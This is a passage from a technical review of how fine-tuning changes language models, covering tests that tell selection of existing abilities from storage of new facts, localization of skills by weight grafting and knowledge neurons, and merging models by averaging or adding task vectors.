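Much of what fine-tuning teaches is new but depends on something the base model already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built such cases. They took a relation that models know, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on sentences about a fictional book in which the emblem of Paris is the crab. The training data never mentioned continents, and they tested whether the model would also choose the crab for Munich.

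If such a training set has 60 places on six continents, a model can memorise 60 separate pairs, or it can learn six new labels and apply them to groups it already has. Accuracy on new places helps show which of these a model did. Training accuracy does not, because all 11 models reached perfect accuracy on their training examples. Accuracy on new places varied widely across the 70 relations.

Mehri and Schütze could predict this accuracy from the base model. They trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the base model's hidden values at the place's name. Across the relations, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with each fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases. The base model's ability to state the original answers had a weaker correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when they controlled for the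 classifier's accuracy.

A model that can state a fact may therefore still fail to build on it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts "inert" and facts that support new learning "active". Mistakes followed the same pattern. A model that gave Munich the zebra had in effect placed Munich in Asia. The classifier's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the mistakes. For the base model's three most likely answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

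The evidence is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not change how a relation was encoded and then repeat the fine-tuning. The correlation held when they controlled for the number of training examples, the number of possible answers and how often the names occur in a large body of pretraining text. It also held when they used 13 other kinds of label instead of animals.

### Facts the base model did not have

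Apart from experiments with artificial tables, the strongest evidence that fine-tuning stores knowledge comes from teaching models new facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that, before fine-tuning, six base models with 1 to 8 billion weights correctly answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of questions about two sets of facts, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. If a model answers most of these questions correctly after fine-tuning, the answers must have come from the fine-tuning data.

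However, a model may store a fact in a form that it can hardly use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights learned twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. They answered unfamiliar questions better after training on varied statements of a fact than after training on one repeated statement, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. According to a review of earlier work in *The Future of Facts* (2026), models learn new facts slowly, and training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A". The review also cites evidence that fine-tuning may mainly teach models to extract facts they learned in pretraining.

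Fine-tuning on facts usually also teaches the model the form of the answers. To separate the two effects, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts facts by whether the base model knows them. The facts are unrelated, so learning one should not help with another. Improvement on known facts in the training set shows that the model has learned how to answer, while improvement on unknown ones shows that it has stored something new. A third set, which the base model knows but which is not in the training data, shows what the model forgets. The paper reports that training on unknown facts makes models forget facts they already knew.

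Some facts are already partly known to the base model before fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied pairs of medical terms and their official codes, and found that models learned a pair faster if the base model already weakly associated the two. The same pair can be partly known to one model and new to another, so whether fine-tuning selects or stores a fact depends on the base model as well as the data.

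### How to tell selection from storage

Accuracy before and after training cannot distinguish the two, because an ability that a model has but does not show looks the same as one that is missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information training adds. They record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, subtract the finished model's average loss on test examples, and add up the differences:

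EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss]

Suppose two models each see 1,000 examples, and the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.2 bits in both. If the first model's loss stays at 1 for 20 examples and then drops to 0.2, its total loss above the final value is 20 × 0.8 = 16 bits. If the second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, it averages 0.4 bits above the final value, for a total of 400 bits. The first model had to learn much less from the data than the second.

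The measure counts only information that helps with new examples. If the labels are random, training cannot improve the model's predictions on new examples, so the measure is close to zero even if the model has memorised every training label. A low value can therefore mean that training selected an existing ability or that it stored isolated items. Testing the model on both trained and untrained items distinguishes the two.

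A third possibility is that fine-tuning teaches a general skill the base model lacked. Gröger and colleagues tested this with rules that assign one of three answers to a list of invented words. Before training, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the base model's hidden values. It could for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and training one vector per layer was then enough for the model to learn those rules. For a rule based on the number of vowels, the classifier failed and accuracy with the trained vectors stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. A large LoRA adapter, however, reached 55% on one model and 52% on another when tested on words that were not in the training data. Since the adapter could not have memorised those answers, it had apparently learned part of a new rule.

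| What fine-tuning did | Works on untrained items? | Readable in the base model beforehand? | Is one vector per layer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected an ability (first letter) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored items (lookup table) | No | No | Up to about 200 entries |
| Taught a new skill (vowel count) | Partly | No | No |

None of these tests is sufficient alone. A linear classifier can miss knowledge that the model encodes nonlinearly, and the vowel results come from only two models.

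Gueta and colleagues measured loss on held-out test examples, so memorising the training examples cannot explain the low-loss regions they found. Fine-tuning must have selected abilities that RoBERTa already had, taught it new general skills, or done some of each. Fitting a new output layer to the unmodified base model for each dataset would show how much of each ability was already readable. Training one vector to add at each layer would show how much more a constant shift could bring out. Any further improvement from full fine-tuning would be the best candidate for something new in the weights.

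## Finding a skill or a fact in a subset of the weights

If full fine-tuning adds something new to a model, some of the changed weights must hold it. The clusters and low-loss lines that Gueta and colleagues measured do not show which ones, because a task vector can have a consistent direction and still change every weight. Suppose fine-tuning on a dataset moves each of 100 million weights by 0.0001, with the same pattern of increases and decreases in every run. The task vectors would be identical, each with a length of 1, and the models would cluster perfectly. But the changes to any 10,000 of the weights would have a combined length of only 0.01, so undoing them would barely alter the model's position in weight space.

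A small subset can still matter more than its length suggests. For a small move, the change in loss is roughly

g₁τ₁ + g₂τ₂ + … + gₙτₙ

where τᵢ is how far weight i moved and gᵢ is how steeply the loss changes with that weight. If the loss is thousands of times more sensitive to a few weights than to the rest, those few could produce most of the improvement. To find out, researchers copy a chosen subset into the base model and test the result.

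### Copying a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, called this copying grafting. The grafted model is

θ(grafted) = γ ⊙ θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ(base) = θ(base) + γ ⊙ τ

The mask γ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Interpolation scales every entry of the task vector by the same fraction, while grafting keeps a few entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

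They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, in most experiments with 4,096 examples per class. For each task, they searched for a mask with few ones that gave the grafted model a low loss. Gradient descent cannot work directly with zeros and ones, so they allowed values in between. They began with a mask γ₀ that selects the 0.001% of weights that had moved farthest, and learned a list of numbers S:

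γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − s) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ s, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−S))

Every entry of s starts near 0, which leaves the mask as it was. Raising an entry towards 1 drops a selected weight or adds an unselected one. The search ran for only 100 steps, so the mask stayed small. The search changed only which fine-tuned values to copy, not the values themselves.

The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. This percentage apparently leaves out the embeddings, which stayed frozen. On tasks with one input sentence, the grafted models averaged 91.3, against 92.0 for the fully fine-tuned models. On tasks with two, they averaged 80.9 against 84.3. Each grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score, except that with only 64 examples per class, three of the 13 kept 93% or 94%.

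Keeping 95% of a score is less impressive when the base model already does fairly well. The table compares the learned masks with two other masks of the same size. One selects the weights with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the base model's predictions are to each weight, and the other selects weights at random. QQP is scored by F1 and the other tasks by accuracy.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Learned mask | Most sensitive weights | Random weights |
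|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (inference) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

A random graft of this size should leave the base model almost unchanged. The learned mask recovers all of fine-tuning's improvement over the base model on SST-2, 94% of it on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP. The grafted and fine-tuned models also gave the same answer on 88.9% of QNLI's test questions, compared with the 76% expected if their mistakes were independent.

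Grafted models were less overconfident than fully fine-tuned ones and often did better on unfamiliar data. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the full model scored 62.1% on SNLI, another inference dataset, and the grafted model scored 80.1%. Part of this benefit may come from staying closer to the base model. In one transfer test between inference datasets, the best interpolation between the base and fine-tuned weights scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, while the best graft scored 84.2% and 80.0%.

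### Did the search find the location or create it?

Panigrahi and colleagues found that, when the subset is small, picking the weights that moved most locates a skill much less well than a learned mask. The sum above suggests why, since a weight can move a long way without affecting the loss. *DPI* ranks weights by movement, and it typically keeps at least a hundred times as many weights as these grafts.

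The training method also matters. The successful grafts came from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, a more common optimizer for language models, they found no small subset that worked well. AdamW adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. This probably spreads the useful change over many more weights. Small grafts worked again when the training loss included a penalty on total movement:

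0.001 × Σᵢ |θᵢ(fine-tuned) − θᵢ(base)|

Such a penalty discourages any weight change that doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy, so a model can evidently perform a task well whether or not its skill fits into a few thousand weights. They didn't need the penalty when they trained one model with AdamW on eight tasks at once, and they suggest that training on several tasks together may naturally encourage the skills to occupy separate locations.

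Where a skill is stored can also depend on which weights training is allowed to change. BitFit trains only a network's biases (the added weights b in each layer), and it came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on all four datasets in the table. But copying only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model did not work well. This suggests that the biases can hold the skill, but that ordinary fine-tuning did not store it there.

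The mask search has enough freedom that it could, in principle, assemble a solution that the fine-tuned model does not use. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to copy takes about 125,000 bits, whereas the labels of 8,192 training examples with two possible labels contain at most 8,192 bits. The grafted models did about as well on test data as on training data, so the search did not simply memorise the examples. A useful control would be to run the same search on the weight changes from an unrelated task and measure the resulting accuracy.

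As a partial control, Panigrahi and colleagues learned a separate mask for each task from the model trained on eight tasks. The masks overlapped little, though somewhat more for similar tasks, and each helped mainly its own task and close relatives. They could be this specific because the search used a different task's loss for each mask. Combining the masks of several tasks is a better test, because the search did not optimize them to work together. The combined grafts kept about 70% of the improvement on the chosen tasks and did little for unrelated ones.

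They also report that masks learned from different training sets for the same task overlapped heavily. However, they used the same random seed for every fine-tuning run. Runs with different seeds can have quite different task vectors, so repeating the comparison across seeds would show more clearly whether a task has a stable location.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A graft tests whether a subset is sufficient, meaning that its changes alone produce the skill. To test whether it is necessary, one does the reverse and returns the subset to its base values in the fine-tuned model:

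- sufficient: θ(base) + γ ⊙ τ performs about as well as the fine-tuned model
- necessary: θ(fine-tuned) − γ ⊙ τ loses the skill

Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If a network stores two copies of a lookup table and can read either one, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. If it needs a table in one layer and a mechanism in another layer to read it, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. A subset is the unique location only if no other subset would work as well, which is almost impossible to test exhaustively.

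The results on SST-2 suggest that more than one subset of the weights can recover most of the improvement. The most sensitive weights recovered 90% of it, although they had only a 9% overlap with the learned mask (shared weights divided by all weights in either mask). If the two masks were the same size, they shared about a sixth of their weights, or 1,400. Those shared weights might account for most of the recovery, which could be tested by grafting the other sensitive weights without them. On QNLI, the most sensitive weights recovered only 39% of the improvement, so a good alternative to the learned mask may not be easy to find for every task.

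### Layers and attention heads in larger models

Studies of larger models have mostly tested whole layers or attention heads, which are much coarser than individual weights. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied runs of neighbouring layers between models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used six sets of three models, each containing a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions and a version trained to reason through problems.

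To choose the layers, they measured how similar the hidden values in each part of a model were to those in every other part. They then looked for the run of layers whose place in this pattern differed most between the base model and the reasoning model. The chosen runs made up 15 to 35% of the layers. The shift in a layer's place was essentially uncorrelated (−0.014) with the size of its weight changes, which also suggests that the size of weight changes is a poor guide to where a skill is located.

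Copying the chosen layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, with no further training, raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on 87 mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder competitions. Copying equally long runs of layers from elsewhere in the reasoning model lowered accuracy on average. The same 87 problems were used to choose the layers, but accuracy also rose in five of the six models on 413 other problems from the same collection.

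The grafted models also wrote longer solutions, which alone could have improved their results. To test this, Lee and colleagues forced unmodified models to keep writing. This did not consistently reproduce the gains, though on the 87 problems it worked better than grafting for two models.

The most informative test of necessity used a medical model and the instruction-tuned model it came from. Copying six layers from the medical model into its parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Putting the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model did not lower its accuracy, which was 73.8% after the swap. The changes in the six layers were enough to transfer much of the skill, but the medical model did not need them, presumably because its other layers had learned overlapping things.

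The location found for a skill can also depend on how far training has gone. Lee and colleagues took seven layers from successive stages of OLMo 3 7B's training on worked solutions and copied them into the base model. The gain on the 87 problems reached 14.6 points with layers from step 20,000, then fell to 8.0 or less with layers from the last two stages. The gains varied widely between repeated tests, but this fall appeared in all of them. The seven layers may rely more on changes elsewhere in the model later in training.

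In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They found that setting the output of as few as five attention heads to zero could cut performance on an ability by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. Zeroing a head tests whether an ability needs it, but unlike returning weights to their base values, it also removes what the head learned in pretraining. The heads could therefore be essential to mathematics even if fine-tuning never changed them.

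Switching off heads can also improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of up to three heads that helped with a task when switched off, and tested each set on new examples. Switching off the heads raised accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and accuracy on programming problems from 47.8% to 53.0% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also prove that, in a very simple attention model, training on two conflicting tasks can concentrate the conflict in one head. Switching off that head helps one task and harms the other, even though training has found the best compromise between them. A large effect from switching off a component therefore does not show that the component stores the skill.

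### New facts, one word at a time

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* looked for the weights that a model uses to recall newly learned facts. The researchers invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors, and fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on about 10,000 sentences and questions describing the films. They then gave each model an actor's name followed by "starred in a movie with" and checked whether the right co-star was among its five most likely continuations.

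A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through all the layers, and the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers can therefore use the fine-tuned weights for some tokens and the base model's weights for the others. This method keeps the results of earlier steps, whereas the more common method of replacing hidden values also overwrites the information those values contained.

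Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else restored almost none of it. This suggests two routes to the answer. On the "enrichment" route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, and the base model's weights carry it forward. On the "recall" route, the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token, even though the base model processed the name.

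Either route was sometimes enough by itself, so the near-zero result without both shows only that a model needs at least one of them. The recall route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment route. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with the fine-tuned weights at every token except the last, so other tokens can apparently pick up the enriched information and pass it on.

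These results show where in a sentence the new weights matter, but each swap used all of the model's weights at the chosen position. To narrow down the recall route, the researchers trained two more versions of each model. The first was trained on each pair of actors in both orders, and the second on only one order, so the second learned the form of the task but not the reverse pairs used in the test.

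They then copied parts of the first version into the second at the last token. For Gemma and Llama, copying two kinds of component in the last quarter of the layers was enough to recover most of the missing accuracy: the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, and the matrices that combine the outputs of the attention heads. When they started from the base model instead, the recall route also needed attention weights trained on the form of the task. The attention weights thus seem to determine what the model looks for, and the later components supply the particular name. Gröger and colleagues found a similar split between the ability to look something up and the entries in the table.

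The located components are large. In the Llama model, the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers contain about 200 million of its 1.2 billion weights. Many of those weights may be irrelevant, but the experiments did not include a search for a smaller subset.

The routes also depend on how the model learned the facts. With a lower learning rate and ordinary text mixed into the training data, each route was weaker on its own, though the overall pattern was similar. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films instead of sentences made from templates.

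### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Some researchers have claimed much more precise locations for facts learned in pretraining. In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that a fact such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa) depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", which are single hidden units in the feed-forward networks. To find them, they gave each neuron a score:

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(t·w̄) dt

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal value, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that value, and P′ is its slope. If everything else stays the same, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the neuron raises the probability of the right answer. A high score therefore shows that a neuron influences the answer, which it could do without storing the fact.

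Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Switching off the second neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. They conclude that these neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

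The neurons also had a limited effect on the model's choices. In the tests of whether words like "these" agree with their nouns, switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right form and the wrong one. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which editing such neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

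This is strong evidence that an answer doesn't depend on those neurons alone. It is weaker evidence that they store nothing, because a network with several copies of a fact would also keep its answer after losing one. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier research that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate groups that can each express the same fact, so no single group would be necessary.

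Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits facts by changing the weights of one feed-forward network. It changed the target statement at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, but the change rarely carried over to related statements. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

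The second failure is stronger evidence against the claim that ROME changes knowledge. A model that understands the two phrases as synonyms should treat them alike, but the edit seems to have affected only one wording. The first failure does not show that the edit was in the wrong place, because models often fail to reverse facts they learned through ordinary training.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts do not correspond to a fixed set of neurons. It proposed that the relevant neurons depend on the question and that attention helps select them. This agrees with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that some components serve one fact in one question format.

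In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) went further and argued that knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small route information rather than store it. Many of these neurons scored highly on at least 16 of 20 unrelated prompts, and switching off the top 20 for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. But these results come from one layer of a small model, and earlier layers may work differently.

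The view that feed-forward networks store facts still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence from probing and editing such networks strong, and builds its own fact-storing networks on that basis. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also found that feed-forward networks and parts of the attention mechanism both matter for new facts. A whole set of feed-forward networks can store facts even if no single fact is stored in a few particular neurons.

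The best recent case for single neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the name of one person or place across many phrases. They studied 200 well-known names in seven models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six of 28 layers, which would fit an enrichment route that begins at the name.

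To test whether the model needs the neuron, Yona and colleagues reversed the neuron's signal and often made it stronger. For 131 of the 200 names, this damaged recall of facts about that name without disrupting the model in general. For Barack Obama, multiplying the signal by −3 cut a measure of recall from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall for Donald Trump hardly changed. But a strong reversed signal could interfere with recall even if the model didn't need the neuron, so switching the neuron off would be a fairer test.

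To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the neuron to the value it would have for that name. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. The right answer was among the five most likely continuations for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when they used another name's neuron. They chose the signal strength separately for each name, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength would. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models, except for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where nearly all the neurons were in the same places. This is consistent with Wang's finding that post-training leaves hidden units in place.

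Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts stored across the network. They also argue that the neurons represent a person or place rather than a particular word, because misspellings, abbreviations and translations often activate the same neuron. Their list of neurons suggests this is only partly true, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Yona and colleagues recorded each neuron's response at the last token of the name, so in these cases the neuron may be responding mainly to the final word.

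## Combining and editing models by arithmetic on their weights

If the loss on a task is low everywhere between two models, anyone can average their weights and get a working model without further training. Song and Zheng give a limit on how badly this can go:

L(average) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (M/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where M is the largest curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope can change. Models fine-tuned from one base model lie close together, which keeps the right-hand side small. In a round bowl with curvature M, averaging lowers the loss by exactly the amount that this formula allows it to rise. The distance between two models therefore determines how much is at stake, and the shape of the landscape between them determines whether averaging helps or hurts.

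The limit applies to one loss at a time. Suppose a translation model has a translation loss of 0.2, and a nearby model trained on something else has a translation loss of 1.0. The formula then only keeps the translation loss of the weight-averaged model from rising much above 0.6. So a low-loss region makes it possible to average models that are already good at the same task. Combining different skills in one model, or removing one skill and keeping the rest, requires more than a low-loss region.

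### Averaging runs on one task

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) relied on the finding of Neyshabur and colleagues that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a basin. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the models. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model and tries adding the others to the average in order of accuracy, keeping each only if the soup's accuracy on held-out images does not fall. The table also includes an ensemble, which runs every model and averages the outputs. The last column gives the average accuracy over five test sets whose images, such as sketches, differ from the training photographs.

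| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ordinary images, so averaging every model can hurt performance. Wortsman and colleagues point out that a high learning rate, for example, can take a run into a different basin, and that the greedy method can leave such a run out. The greedy method would also guard against including models from the kind of minority region that Juneja and colleagues found.

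With a much larger model, ViT-G, the greedy soup reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.78% for the best single model and 90.88% for the previous record. On 50,000 test images, the soup classified about 80 more correctly than the best single model.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging two models helped more when their task vectors were closer to a right angle. The round bowl predicts this. For two task vectors of length a with an angle φ between them, averaging lowers the loss by

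(M/4)a²(1 − cos φ)

which is zero if the vectors are identical and grows as they diverge. Varying the training settings produces larger angles, and so better soups. The method still works on language models, as the *Trajectory Soup* experiments showed, but the gains are small.

### The centroid as a starting point

Gueta and colleagues used averaging to find a better starting point for fine-tuning. For each of 12 datasets, they averaged the models fine-tuned on the other datasets, then trained only the averaged model's biases on the remaining dataset. Mean accuracy was 65.54% when training started from the averaged model and 61.51% when it started from the base model. The averaged model was the better starting point on nine datasets, about equal on two and worse on one.

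The three largest gains were on RTE (11.2 points), MNLI (9.8) and QNLI (8.9). All three are inference datasets, and the centroid for each included models trained on the other two. Ordinary transfer from a related task could explain these gains. Starting from a single model fine-tuned on a related dataset would be a useful control.

The runs from the base model also seem to have learned very little. Their scores of 62.17% on BoolQ, 68.38% on MRPC and 69.13% on CoLA match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. On SST-2, bias-only training reached 78.8% from the base model and 84.9% from the centroid, both well short of what Panigrahi and colleagues achieved with biases alone on the same kind of model. The centroid may therefore help a model learn faster without raising the accuracy it could eventually reach.

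The paper also reports its average gain inconsistently, as 4.03 points in the table, 4.04 in the text and 3.06 in the abstract. A second table, for training on at most 1,000 examples, reports a gain of 10.66 points, but all 12 entries in its centroid row are identical to those for the full datasets. That is expected for CB and WNLI, which have fewer than 1,000 training examples, but hardly possible for MNLI, which has about 393,000. Six of the base model's entries are also the same in both tables, but these could be correct, because two are for the small datasets and the other four are for datasets where the model apparently always gave the most common answer. The 10.66-point gain may therefore come from comparing a base model trained on at most 1,000 examples with a centroid trained on the full datasets, and it needs checking against the published version.

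### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, went beyond averaging and treated task vectors as edits that one can add or remove:

θ(new) = θ(base) + λτ

To teach a model several tasks, researchers set τ to the sum of the tasks' vectors, and to make it forget a task, they set τ to that task's vector with the sign reversed. They choose the strength λ by testing on held-out data.

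To test forgetting, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments rated highly toxic, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model and used an automatic classifier to check 1,000 outputs for toxicity. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to see whether the edit had harmed the model's general language ability.

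| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Train to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10^10 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting a task vector moves the base model's weights directly away from the fine-tuned model's. For the model to forget the target task but keep its other abilities, this move must leave the target task's region while the losses on other tasks stay flat. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, but left average accuracy on the target task at 60.9%.

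For addition, the sum of two CLIP task vectors kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. Low loss in the convex hull cannot explain this, because the sums usually lie outside the hull. With T tasks,

θ(base) + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_T) = (1 − Tλ)θ(base) + λ(θ₁ + … + θ_T)

so the base model's share is negative whenever λ exceeds 1/T. The usual default is 0.4, which for eight tasks gives the base model a share of −2.2. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, tested both kinds of point with RoBERTa-base models for 12 language tasks. The centroid scored 56.3 on average and the sum with λ = 0.4 scored 62.6, compared with 81.1 for the separate models. The centroid's low score may seem to contradict the hull results, but Gueta and colleagues fitted a new output layer and compared averages over many datasets.

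The squared-distance model also fails here. Suppose each task's loss rises equally fast in every direction, and the task vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The share of a task's excess loss that remains after adding T vectors is

(1 − λ)² + (T − 1)λ²

With eight tasks, the best choice is λ = 1/T = 1/8, which leaves seven eighths of the base model's excess loss. At λ = 0.4, the excess loss would be 1.48 times that of the base model. In practice, He and colleagues got 69.2% accuracy on eight image tasks with λ = 0.4, using a CLIP model that scored 48.3% before fine-tuning. Each task's loss must therefore be much less sensitive to the other tasks' vectors than to its own.

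### Why edits interfere

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to a right angle, but even edits at exactly right angles can interfere with each other. In a network with output v·w·x, where the weights v and w both start at 1, raising v to 2 adds x to the output, and raising w to 3 adds 2x. These edits are at right angles because they change different weights. If their effects added, making both edits would give an output of 4x, but the output is 6x because the weights multiply each other.

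*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested how much non-linearity matters in CLIP by replacing the fine-tuned models with linear approximations, in which the effects of weight changes add up. The approximations were less accurate after addition, so real models benefit from the non-linear part. However, the approximations kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy when added together, and were better at forgetting. Non-linearity therefore seems to make individual edits stronger and combinations less predictable.

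Edits can interfere even in a linear model. If a model is at the lowest point for task A, adding the full task vector for task B raises the loss on A by about

½ τ_Bᵀ H_A τ_B

where H_A is the matrix of curvatures of task A's loss. The formula does not contain task A's own vector, so the angle between the two vectors makes no difference. What matters is whether B's vector points in a direction to which task A is sensitive. Lying in one basin does not settle this either, because a basin belongs to one loss. Two edits can both leave the loss on general text low while one destroys what the other added.

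Measurements on language models are consistent with this. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights on eight GLUE tasks, then merged all eight versions of each model with each of five methods (*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*). The choice of tasks had a statistically significant effect on how much merging damaged performance, but the choice of method did not. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B after plain averaging.

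| Task | Separate model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| RTE (inference) | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI (inference about pronouns) | 78.9% | 19.7% |

Some of these failures may come from how the merged models choose labels rather than from lost knowledge. All five methods scored exactly 63.2% on QQP with this model, which suggests that each merged model gave nearly every example the same label. On WNLI, which has two labels, the merged model's score of 19.7% is far worse than guessing, so it must still have been responding systematically. Fitting a new output layer, as Gueta and colleagues did, would help show how much the merged models still encode.

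Cao and colleagues also merged public LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group lost no more than 10% on any task. Measures of conflict between the weights, including opposite signs and the cosine between task vectors, barely predicted these losses. Differences between the models' hidden values predicted them much better.

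They explain this with a limit on how closely one merged representation can match several others. For hidden representations with d dimensions that lie up to Δ apart, the worst-case squared error is Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)), which approaches Δ²/2 when d is large. The worst case occurs when many representations are all equally far apart. For only two that are Δ apart, the midpoint has a squared error of Δ²/4 from each. The argument fits the observation that merging many tasks is harder than merging two, but it doesn't mean that a particular pair must fail.

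### Merging small subsets of weights

If interference comes from each task vector changing weights that other tasks need, one remedy is to change fewer weights. He and colleagues adapted the grafting method of Panigrahi and colleagues for this. For each task, they search for a mask γ that keeps the loss of θ(base) + γ ⊙ τ low, with a penalty on the size of the mask, until it selects about 1% of the weights. They then combine the selected changes:

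θ(merged) = θ(base) + γ′₁ ⊙ τ₁ + … + γ′_T ⊙ τ_T

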